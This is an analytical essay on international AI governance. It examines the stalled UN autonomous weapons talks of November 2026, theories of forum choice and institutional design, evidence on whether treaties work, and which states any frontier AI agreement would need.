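*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. He told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of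 procedure. Delegates worked informally all week and could not carry out the planned review of the convention. They also kept observers and campaign groups out of many discussions, according to Stop Killer Robots.

The parties reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews reports that the instrument will deal with how international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and may include other measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

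The wording is weaker than the seven countries wanted. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Rauf says Russia also insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) lists Israel as another opponent.

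A lack of agreed definitions is the easiest of the five causes to set aside. The experts agreed on enough definitions in September to describe the elements of an instrument, yet the main opponents were no more willing to accept binding rules in November. The limited mandate results from their opposition. Procedure took up most of the conference's formal sessions, but the United States could have refused a negotiating mandate even if the agenda had been adopted on the first morning.

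Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the conference, or about three-quarters of the parties if all of them belong to the convention. A body that voted by two-thirds could have given them their mandate. Whether a treaty is worth having without Russia, the United States and Israel, which held out, depends on its purpose. A treaty to limit what the leading military powers build needs their consent in any forum. But the supporters can do a good deal by themselves to keep the weapons out of most other armies and make their use disreputable.

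### Staying in the convention or leaving it

The strongest reason to stay is that the opponents are still taking part and have agreed to work on a text. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The expert group can build on its September text. If supporters left now, Russia could say they had abandoned an agreed process, and governments that supported a treaty only if the military powers took part might drop out.

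The reason to leave is that the new mandate keeps the veto. The group must agree by consensus on the instrument and its legal form, so in 2028 the same governments can refuse for the same reasons. The parties accepted a similar compromise in 2021, and five years later they had still not begun to negotiate a treaty. Meanwhile, armies are developing and using these weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

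A new government in one of the opposing states might change its position. The American position has shifted since 2023, when the United States was not among the opponents or abstainers in the committee vote on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. But the next American president takes office in January 2029, after the new mandate has run out.

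The General Assembly is the obvious alternative, and Stop Killer Robots named it as one before the conference. It decides by vote and has more members than the convention, which has only 128 parties. At least 35 of the 163 states that called for negotiations in October are therefore outside the convention. Supporters could also start a free-standing conference, as willing governments did to produce the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, the latter through the Oslo Process.

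No government appears to have announced such a process by early December 2026. Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether talks produce anything in the next two years and, if they don't, whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to move. Waiting makes sense only if supporters use the time to prepare, for example by agreeing now on what would count as failure, such as a draft without a single prohibition by early 2028, and by writing a text that another forum could take up the same year. Otherwise they would have nothing ready to negotiate elsewhere when the mandate ends.

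### The same diagnosis for frontier AI

There is little sign that a majority of governments would agree to limits on frontier AI if they had a better forum. Even Russia's draft of November 2026, which set no limits on the most capable models, won the support of only 41 per cent of the UN's members. Some of its opponents might accept a different text. According to EconoTimes, Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural, and Ireland said for the European Union that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Because governments opposed the draft for such different reasons, we can't tell from the vote how many would accept binding rules for OpenAI or its Chinese rivals.

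The refusal of indispensable states explains the stall much better. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier development. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, explains why each resists. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by accepting limits from abroad. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to a model's training process or its confidential weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

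This refusal is at least part of the reason the mandate is missing, and a forum with a stronger mandate would still need the United States and China. Procedural obstruction has hardly mattered, because there has been no binding text to obstruct.

Unsettled facts, on the other hand, are a serious obstacle. Companies carry out most tests of frontier models, and only a handful of public institutes can check the results. Wilkinson and colleagues add that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. Even two governments that wanted a common threshold for dangerous models would struggle to agree on where it lay. Joint testing and a trusted scientific panel would help more than another negotiating body.

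The reason talks stall also depends on the subject. The two indispensable states have already agreed in principle to an incident channel, so something other than their refusal is holding up notification. Shared testing standards are held up partly by a lack of agreed methods. Limits with verification would require both governments to accept something they now reject, so a ministry that moved those talks to another forum would find more sympathetic participants but still lack the two states it needs.

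### Does cooperation have to wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome this resistance. They point to the rivalry between the United States and China, international institutions without enforcement power, and middle powers that care more about access to AI than about restraining it. They also stress that companies have far more resources than regulators. Industry estimates at the time put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the European Union had set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too harmful.

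The paper proposes that a sudden, visible disaster shortens the time for decisions, concentrates authority in fewer hands and makes a veto harder to defend. Its examples are the nuclear safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. It does not claim that a crisis is desirable or always leads to good rules, and it gives the disjointed response to COVID-19 as one of its warnings. It argues that what governments achieve depends on how people understand the event, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination already exist and whether the main actors' incentives align.

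They therefore recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by drafting treaty frameworks and red lines, giving their AI safety institutes formal powers for emergencies, and setting up back channels between officials and experts. The response to Chernobyl supports this advice. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, through an agency that already existed.

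States have sometimes acted before a disaster. In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. But the major powers gave up little by agreeing, since few of them had invested heavily in the weapon. Frontier AI, by contrast, is central to American and Chinese plans for economic and military strength.

The autonomous weapons talks raise a harder problem for the crisis argument. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, and Deen describes repeated strikes on civilians in Sudan, including one that a Sudanese official said had killed more than 150 people. None of this persuaded Russia or the United States to accept a treaty. Defenders of the argument can answer that many of these drones have human pilots and that steady harm lacks the shock of a single event. But they would then need to say beforehand what size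 and kind of event would be enough, because otherwise they could dismiss any disaster that fails to produce an agreement as the wrong sort of crisis.

A crisis could also make the two main powers less cooperative. If an AI agent damaged a power grid, the victim might suspect an attack and speed up its own programme. The incident channel of September 2026 followed a series of intrusions by AI agents, which suggests that smaller events can lead to modest agreements. This is some evidence that crises prompt agreement, but it also weakens the claim that governments must wait for a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

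The practical advice for a ministry choosing a forum holds despite most of these objections. A draft notification rule and a tested list of contacts would be useful whether the opening comes from a disaster, a summit or an election.

### Use, select, change or create

Once a ministry knows why talks stalled, it can compare its options. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal reduced them to four. States can use the institution that already handles the subject, select another existing one, change an institution's rules, or create a new one. The table applies these choices to autonomous weapons.

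| Choice | What treaty supporters would do | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Work under the 2027–2028 mandate | The opponents can refuse again in 2028 |
| Select | Take the experts' text to the General Assembly | Supporters need a new mandate, and the opponents may ignore the result |
| Change | Ask the convention's parties to decide by vote | The holdouts would have to give up their own veto |
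| Create | Open a separate conference for willing states | Hosts must supply money, staff and rules, and persuade others to come |

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal argued that governments tend to consider the options in this order. Officials have limited time and information, so they stay with a familiar body while its results are good enough and turn to harder and less predictable options only when they aren't. This describes the autonomous weapons talks well, but it is less reliable as advice because the easiest option may not address the cause of the stall. For example, changing the rules is normally easier than building an institution, but in a consensus forum it may be the one option the holdouts can certainly block.

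Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) expected a coalition of states to challenge an existing institution when the coalition is dissatisfied with it, cannot reform it from within, and has a credible alternative outside it. The coalition can then shift to another existing body or found a competitor. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency as a competitor in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewable power.

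Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty come close to meeting all three conditions. They are dissatisfied, they cannot remove the veto, and they have an alternative in the General Assembly. It is uncertain whether enough of them would finance a conference and ratify its treaty, which takes far more commitment than voting for a resolution.

The theory fits frontier AI poorly because a dissatisfied coalition would find hardly any existing bodies to challenge. A new body could not rely on shared anger at an older one, so it would have to attract members by doing something useful, such as running tests or passing on warnings.

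### Running two tracks at once

A ministry can also open a second forum while the first continues. This makes sense when nobody can tell whether the first will recover, or when leaving it would offend states whose consent will matter later. The UN's discussions of state conduct in cyberspace are the best-known example.

From 2004, the General Assembly gave this subject to a series of small expert groups, which met in private and decided by consensus. Two groups followed the deadlock of 2017. Russia sponsored one that was open to every UN member, and the United States backed another expert group, with 25 members. Dozens of states voted for each proposal.

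The open group adopted a report by consensus in March 2021 and the expert group followed in May, although many diplomats had feared that the two groups would produce rival sets of rules. Both reports reaffirmed the eleven voluntary norms from 2015. The experts also noted that international humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict, which eased one of the disputes that had kept their predecessors from agreeing. Later that year, Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming the two reports.

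Several features kept the groups from diverging. Every country in the smaller group could also sit in the larger one, and both answered to the General Assembly. Neither could adopt a text if a participating major power objected. Most importantly, both started from the same eleven norms.

Their sponsors kept competing over what should come next. In late 2020, before the first open group had finished, Russia won approval for a second to run until 2025. France, Egypt and others promoted a permanent "programme of action" instead. Delegates still argued about access for non-governmental organisations and whether cyberspace needed new binding law. In July 2025 they agreed by consensus on a single permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It was to begin work in 2026 and would also decide by consensus.

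The two tracks kept the rivals talking and led them back to one forum after seven years. They did not produce a treaty, and the norms are still voluntary. Running both tracks also took time and staff, which small delegations were least able to spare. The same problem has appeared in AI diplomacy, where Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue.

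Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty already have the beginnings of a second track in the UN forum that the Assembly created in 2024. They could use it to draft the prohibitions that the Geneva mandate leaves out, then offer them to the expert group in 2028 or take them elsewhere. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the eleven norms, so two general negotiations could easily start from incompatible drafts. Separate tracks are more promising if each handles a different task. For instance, the United States and China could work on incident notification while a wider group develops methods for testing models.

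## Comparing forums by their design

A ministry choosing between forums has to compare how they work. Most of the rules that matter are in a founding charter or resolution, which governments can rarely rewrite. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), give the example of Japan and Germany, which have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision to exclude them from permanent membership of the UN Security Council.

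### What each feature buys and what it costs

Open membership gives a forum's decisions legitimacy and extends them to countries where a developer might otherwise move to escape a rule. A closed forum can require more of its members and use its entry conditions to find out which governments are serious, since a state that plans to ignore the rules won't make major changes to get in. The WTO, for instance, makes applicants change their domestic laws before they join. A club on frontier AI could require each member to run a public testing institute, but that would shut out many poorer countries, and excluded states may undermine the rules.

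A wide scope gives delegates more to trade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement might offer access to computing power in return for reporting duties. But each extra subject takes time to negotiate and gives governments another chance to hold up the deal for a concession. Failure to agree on one subject can also prevent agreement on the others.

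Majority voting makes decisions easier to reach, while consensus reassures states that expect to lose votes. Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations in *Decision-Making in International Organizations* and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. She argues that this made decision-making more opaque. Under consensus, a government can often stop a text in a private meeting, without a recorded vote to show that it objected. The written rule can also differ from practice. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members hardly ever hold one.

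If a chair or secretariat controls the draft, delegates get one coherent text sooner, but they may feel less committed to it. Limits on debate also speed up decisions but can reduce their quality and legitimacy, according to Polat's *Constitutions of international organisations*, which compares more than 110 bodies.

A secretariat with powers of its own can do a job once for all members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, collects balance-of-payments figures so that members don't each have to gather them. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, call granting such powers delegation, and distinguish it from pooling, in which governments give up their vetoes and decide together. In their account, delegation reduces the work of cooperating, which is greater in larger organisations with broader agendas. Governments worry, however, that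 an agency will waste money or gradually extend its authority.

A forum that admits AI companies gains evidence from their tests, but the companies can also use that access to weaken the rules. Researchers and campaign groups can check what companies tell delegates, but hearing more people takes longer, and some diplomats speak less frankly in front of outsiders.

Monitoring lets members check whether others are keeping a promise and whether a breach was deliberate. It requires disclosure, which China and AI developers both have reasons to resist. Enforcement penalizes breaches, but governments usually have to impose the penalties themselves, as they do at the WTO, and absorb some of the harm. Penalties won't deter anyone if members have no interest in imposing them.

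If members can amend the rules easily, they can correct mistakes and keep up with new models. But a government can also use an amendment to reopen a settled bargain, and companies are less sure what to plan for.

A forum can do little without money. Compulsory contributions pay for permanent staff, but the largest contributors usually expect more control, as they have through weighted votes at the IMF and the World Bank. Governments agree to voluntary funding more readily, but a donor can withdraw it when the work becomes inconvenient.

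### Matching the design to the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that governments design institutions deliberately to deal with particular obstacles to cooperation. They compare institutions on five dimensions: membership, scope, centralisation, control and flexibility. Centralisation means that a single body performs important tasks, which can be as modest as collecting information. Control is how members make collective decisions, especially by voting. Flexibility is how the rules adapt to new circumstances.

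Sixteen conjectures connect these dimensions to the obstacles. Each predicts what governments will choose as an obstacle gets worse, all else being equal.

| Obstacle | An example in frontier AI | Design the conjectures predict |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: states prefer different agreements | Whose companies must slow down most? | More members, wider scope, more flexibility |
| Enforcement: states gain by cheating | A secret training run could give one country a lead | Fewer members, wider scope, more centralisation |
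| Number: many states matter, and some matter more | Every country uses AI, but few build frontier models | Wider scope, more centralisation, less control for each state, less flexibility, more control for large contributors |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | Has a company broken the limit? | More centralisation |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | How dangerous will the next model be? | More centralisation, stronger vetoes, more flexibility |
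| Uncertainty about preferences | Does a government want safety or an advantage? | Fewer members |

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the prediction that centralisation increases with uncertainty about behaviour. Suppose several governments agree to stop their companies from training models above a certain size. Each gains 3 points a year while all comply. A government that secretly lets a company break the limit gains 5 a year until the others find out. The agreement then collapses, and everyone gains 1 a year.

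Whether cheating pays depends on how much a government values the future. Let *d* be the value it places on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now, so that 0.7 means 70 per cent. If the others take *k* years to discover the breach, complying is at least as good as cheating when:

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

If discovering a breach takes one year, any government with a *d* of at least 0.5 complies. If it takes three years, *d* has to be at least 0.79. A government with a *d* of 0.7 would therefore keep the agreement if the others could catch a breach within a year, and break it if they needed three years.

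A shared inspectorate that shortened the delay could sustain this agreement without power to punish. The calculation assumes no false alarms, but evidence about training runs would often be ambiguous, and one mistaken accusation could end the agreement. The inspectorate would therefore also have to judge whether an apparent breach was real and deliberate.

Agreements should be more flexible when there is more uncertainty about the state of the world. The same governments have to choose a size limit without knowing how training methods will develop. Suppose they set it at 100 units of computing power because smaller models seem safe. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year, after three years a company could use 12.5 units to build a model as capable as the original 100-unit one, and the treaty would not cover it.

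The governments could put the limit in an annex and revise it every year, or let the whole agreement expire after three years unless they renew it. The Antarctic Treaty delayed easier revision for much longer. For its first thirty years, while the parties learned how it worked, they could change it only unanimously. After that, any of them could call for renegotiation under majority rule.

Revision is easier in a small group. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements among forty or so countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. Uncertainty makes governments want both flexibility and vetoes, but a veto could block changes to the limit in the annex. Governments could let a majority revise the limit while allowing any state to opt out of a change. But if a state that opted out hosted a leading developer, the revision might achieve little.

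Some of the conjectures conflict over how many members a forum should have. A limit on frontier AI tempts members to cheat, which favours a smaller group, but it also creates a dispute over who bears the burden, which favours a larger one. One option is to keep the group small to reduce cheating and settle the dispute by adding other issues to the deal.

The conjectures predict which designs rational governments will choose, which is weaker than evidence that those designs work. Governments may also have other reasons for choosing a design. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) describes the argument that states create informal bodies because global problems have changed as "weak and incomplete". In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that an organisation's mix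 of democracies and autocracies is associated with its design, but only among general-purpose organisations. The framework is most useful for spotting a mismatch, such as a forum that cannot detect breaches even though its members are strongly tempted to cheat.

### Which designs have worked

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. It pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

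In those five weaker fields, the researchers compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed better results. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker results, although the summary calls this pattern only suggestive.

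A ministry can't use these findings to estimate how much an enforcement clause would reduce breaches. The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the researchers put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, which is normally an estimate divided by its standard error. A high Z-statistic can come from a large effect or from a small one measured precisely.

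The researchers published some of their planned comparisons in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched the data until something looked significant. Their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included tests of both enforcement and the number of countries. It counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, but the later summary mentions only sanctions and expulsion as examples. The result may therefore offer little evidence about public criticism, which is often the only pressure a new forum can apply.

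Selection effects are a more serious problem. They arise when the states that join a treaty, or the problems for which governments choose a design, already differ from the rest. Suppose forty of a hundred governments already make AI companies report serious failures, and the same forty sign a treaty that requires it. All the members then require reporting and no other state does, even though the treaty changed nothing. Comparing each country before and after it joined would show this.

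Selection can distort comparisons between designs in either direction. Governments may accept penalties most readily where they expect to comply anyway, which makes enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also save strong enforcement for subjects where they are most tempted to cheat, as Koremenos and colleagues would expect, which makes enforcement look less effective than it is. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, describes some problems as "benign" because the states involved want much the same thing. Some researchers think this explains why the European Union met its ozone targets quickly.

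The result for small forums has the same weakness. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier suggests that governments in smaller venues may simply be more like-minded. Similarly, economic organisations may do well because trade agreements give governments and exporters benefits they want to keep. A ministry that took incident notification to the OECD would gain an experienced secretariat, but not those commercial incentives unless it also linked notification to trade.

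### What helps an organisation decide

A treaty can change behaviour only if its negotiators finish it, so a ministry also needs to know which forums reach decisions. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) examined tens of thousands of decisions that the main bodies of 30 organisations made between 1980 and 2011. They measured annual growth in output, so that a rise from 10 decisions to 12 counts the same as a rise from 500 to 600 and small bodies can be compared with very productive ones.

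Greater use of majority or weighted voting increased output in the long run. Delegating more authority to a secretariat or court did not do so by itself, nor did giving companies, experts and campaign groups more access. But outside access increased output where governments had given up more of their vetoes, and delegation did so where outsiders had more access. These results suggest that inviting AI companies into a consensus forum will do little by itself to produce decisions, because a single government can ignore their advice and block the text.

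Output is only part of performance, as Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge, and an organisation can pass many decisions without solving anything. They accounted for differences in membership and scope, but governments may agree to make decisions by vote in organisations where they already trust one another, and this trust could explain some of the extra output.

Neither study covers voluntary bodies in much detail, though these produce most international commitments on AI. The treaty review excluded non-binding agreements. It also excluded bilateral treaties, so it offers no direct guide to a channel between Washington and Beijing. The 30 organisations included APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, whose members mostly make non-binding commitments, but all 30 were established bodies with staff.

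Studies found larger effects when they evaluated a treaty at signature than at ratification or entry into force, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself may change what governments do. If so, talks on a voluntary text could have some of the same effect, which could favour voluntary forums. But governments may instead sign once they have already decided to change.

Voluntary commitments and reviews have a less encouraging record. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. When researchers surveyed informed people in high-income countries eleven months later and again after four years, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*. *Beyond Pledge and Review* compared ways of reviewing countries' progress and concluded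 that reviews alone give governments few incentives to make significant policy changes. A ministry that chooses a voluntary forum should therefore be able to explain why governments would keep their promises, for example because they need each other's warnings.

### One central body or many forums

If design affects results, governments might do better to build one good AI organisation and handle all of AI governance there. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) was an early paper comparing this approach with dividing the work among several forums.

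A central body could gain influence over states and other organisations. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Small delegations would also save money by attending fewer meetings. Finally, a single organisation could avoid contradictory policies. The Montreal Protocol, for example, worked against climate policy by encouraging industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments corrected this only with the later Kigali Amendment.

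The main arguments against centralisation are that a large institution takes a long time to build and may adapt badly. In trade talks, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent in 1947, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. If a central AI body failed, it would fail on many subjects at once, and an ineffective one could hinder better proposals. A central body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide participation.

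Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a manageable mandate could help, but that locking in a poor structure might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps before deciding to centralise.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced AI. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) replied that consolidating governance in one body was premature because the technology changes quickly and governments have different interests. They prefer a network of forums, in which duplicated work serves as an experiment and one body's failure does little damage. Their model is the internet,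 whose technical standards come from a loose group of organisations with no central governing body.

The comparison with the internet works best for technical standards. Network operators have good reason to follow a common protocol because ignoring it cuts them off from other networks. A company that ignores a limit on training, however, may get ahead of its rivals. A network of forums can spread testing methods without much enforcement, but it would be difficult for one to hold anyone to limits that put them at a disadvantage.

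Some evidence also suggests that AI forums are not dividing the work among themselves. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, report that an earlier mapping of more than a hundred AI institutions found only weak differences in their functions. Guey and colleagues see a second centre forming around China's proposed organisation, with development and sovereignty as its priorities. Duplicated work can still serve as an experiment, but only if someone compares the results, and rival groups of states have little reason to do that together.

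A central body would not end this rivalry. Cihon and colleagues warned that the real problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only add complexity. It makes more sense to ask which tasks need a single forum. A shared register of AI incidents becomes more useful with every country that reports to it, while several small groups can try different testing methods and compare them later.

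### A sheet for comparing forums

Guey and colleagues score each body out of five, with a point for each of these features that it has: a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, rules for voting and a clear definition of who belongs. The score measures how much formal structure a body has, but a forum with all five can still be useless to a ministry if a determined opponent has a veto in it. The sheet below therefore has space for short answers and no total score.

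An official can fill in the comparison from a forum's charter, founding resolution, rules of procedure and financial rules, and write "not stated" where these documents don't cover a point. The warning signs are meant for a ministry that wants a binding rule on incident notification, so a ministry with another aim would need to change them.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
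| Which states may join, and who admits them? | Membership article | A state that the rule needs cannot join |
| What may the forum negotiate, and can the result be binding? | Mandate | It may only discuss or exchange views |
| How many objections stop a decision? | Voting rules | One, with no vote if consensus fails |
| Who writes the first draft and chooses the chair? | Rules of procedure | An opponent can delay the choice of chair |
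| What may the secretariat do without new approval? | Secretariat's powers | It cannot receive and pass on incident reports |
| May companies and independent experts submit evidence? | Observer rules | Members must approve each observer by consensus |
| How do members learn of a breach, and what happens next? | Compliance provisions | States report only on themselves, and a breach has no consequence |
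| How do members change the rules? | Amendment article | Every technical update needs ratification by all members |
| Who pays? | Budget provisions | One government can stop the work by withholding money |

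## Deciding which states have to take part

To compare forums, a ministry has to know which states must take part in the agreement it wants. A state is indispensable if the agreement cannot achieve its purpose without that state's compliance, so which states are indispensable depends on the purpose. The Netherlands develops few frontier models, but an agreement to restrict the machines that make advanced chips would achieve little without Dutch compliance.

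One way to find the states that have to take part is to write the aim as an observable result, such as "our government learns within a day that a foreign AI agent has entered our power grid", and then remove one state at a time from the list of members. If the result would still be achieved without a state, that state is useful but not essential. The ministry should also ask whether anyone else could do the missing state's part. A company can let outsiders test its model even if its government has refused to join, but it cannot promise that its government will give up a lead over a rival.

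### Three aims and the states they need

Incident notification needs the fewest states. If the aim is to stop the United States and China from mistaking an accident for an attack, only those two have to take part. If Australia wants to hear about intrusions by American companies' AI agents, it needs the United States to take part but not China. Each new member adds warnings, which are useful even if other governments stay out.

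A small group also makes it easier to define an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Governments have no shared understanding of what an AI incident looks like.

Testing standards need people who know how to test and developers who will give them access. A few public institutes could write a good method without China or even the United States. They would need the developer's cooperation to apply it before a model's release, and the developer's government could forbid that, so the United States matters here mainly because it could block the testing.

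Limits on AI development will work only if both the United States and China take part, because a company under no limit could overtake those that had accepted one. Other states are also needed if they have enough electricity and chips to host a developer that wants to avoid the limits. The number of such states will grow as more countries build large data centres.

| Aim | States it cannot do without | Effect of one missing state |
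|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The state where the system runs and the state that needs the warning | Some warnings never arrive, but the others keep their value |
| Shared testing standards | None to write them; developers' home governments must at least tolerate their use | Some models go untested |
| Limits on development | The United States, China and any state able to host a frontier developer | The limit may fail altogether |

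### Barrett's result on self-enforcing agreements

No court can force a sovereign state to stay in an agreement, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that such agreements can keep many members mainly when each state would gain little from full cooperation, and that only a few states stay when the possible gains are large.

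A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Twenty identical states decide whether to restrain their AI companies. Each state that does so loses 10 points and gives every state, itself included, 4 points. No state acts alone, because it would lose 10 points and gain only 4. If two act, each gains 8, which is still less than the 10 it loses. If three act, each gains 12 and loses 10, so three is the smallest group worth forming.

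Three is also the only group size that lasts. If one of the three states leaves, the other two stop restraining their companies, and the state that left loses its net gain of 2. In a group of four, each member has a net gain of 6, but a member will leave because it would still receive 12 from the other three without restraining its own companies.

Now suppose one state's restraint is worth only 0.6 to each state. Seventeen states have to act before the benefit, 10.2, exceeds the cost, so a group of seventeen holds together.

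| Benefit of one state's restraint to each state | Members of the lasting agreement | Gain per state if all twenty took part | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 70 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 17 | 2 | 85% |

The large agreement achieves most of the possible gain, but that gain is small, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that a treaty on limits is working.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: the states are identical, outsiders get the full benefit without contributing, and members can neither pay nor punish them. The first assumption fails for frontier AI, because two states matter far more than the rest and might sustain a limit by themselves if each could see the other complying. The second fails for notification, since a government outside the arrangement doesn't receive the warnings. But states are still tempted to stay out of an agreement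 on limits, so a club that wants more members has to give them something outsiders lack or penalize staying out.

### When a strict club beats a weak universal rule

Coverage is the share of the regulated activity that falls under the states or companies bound by a rule. In the seven-state example, consensus produced a universal rule of strictness 2, while a club that left out States 1 and 3 adopted a rule of 8. Suppose those two hold 80 per cent of the activity. The club's rule then covers 20 per cent of it, and multiplying strictness by coverage gives:

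Club: 8 × 0.2 = 1.6

Universal rule: 2 × 1 = 2.0

The weak rule does better. The club overtakes it only when its coverage exceeds 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent.

A club in between may also do better. State 3 accepts any rule up to 6. If State 1 holds 60 per cent of the activity and State 3 holds 20, a club that leaves out only State 1 can adopt a rule of 6 with 40 per cent coverage, which yields 2.4. If State 1 holds 20 per cent and State 3 holds 60, the same club covers 80 per cent and yields 4.8. Softening a draft to bring in one large holdout can therefore add more through coverage than it loses in strictness.

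Multiplying coverage by the rule's score leaves out several factors that could reverse the answer. The first is relocation. A club with 40 per cent coverage and a rule scored at 8 starts at 3.2, but falls to 1.6 if half of its companies' activity moves abroad.

Harm may not rise in proportion to the amount of activity a rule leaves out, either. If a single developer anywhere could release a model that helps people build a biological weapon, a rule that covers 90 per cent of development might prevent much less than 90 per cent of the danger.

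A rule's strictness on paper also differs from its effect. A universal rule of strictness 2 might require only what companies already do, in which case it achieves nothing and even the small club achieves more. Or members might obey a rule of strictness 2 but quietly break one of strictness 8. The calculation also describes only a single moment. If the club makes staying outside unattractive enough that State 3 joins, its coverage rises without any change to the rule.

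### Where frontier AI is concentrated

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the recorded computing performance of large AI chip clusters in March 2025, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together roughly 10 per cent. The figures are based on data compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware.

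If computing performance stands in for the regulated activity, these shares can replace the invented ones. The last column shows how strict each group's rule would have to be to match a universal rule of strictness 2.

| Group bound by the rule | Coverage | Strictness needed to match a universal rule of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China only | 90% | 2.2 |
| Everyone except China | 85% | 2.4 |
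| Everyone except the United States | 25% | 8 |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 10% | 20 |

A bilateral limit between the United States and China, if the two could agree on one at all, would need to be only slightly stricter than a universal one. A limit negotiated only by the other countries would have to be ten times as strict as a universal one.

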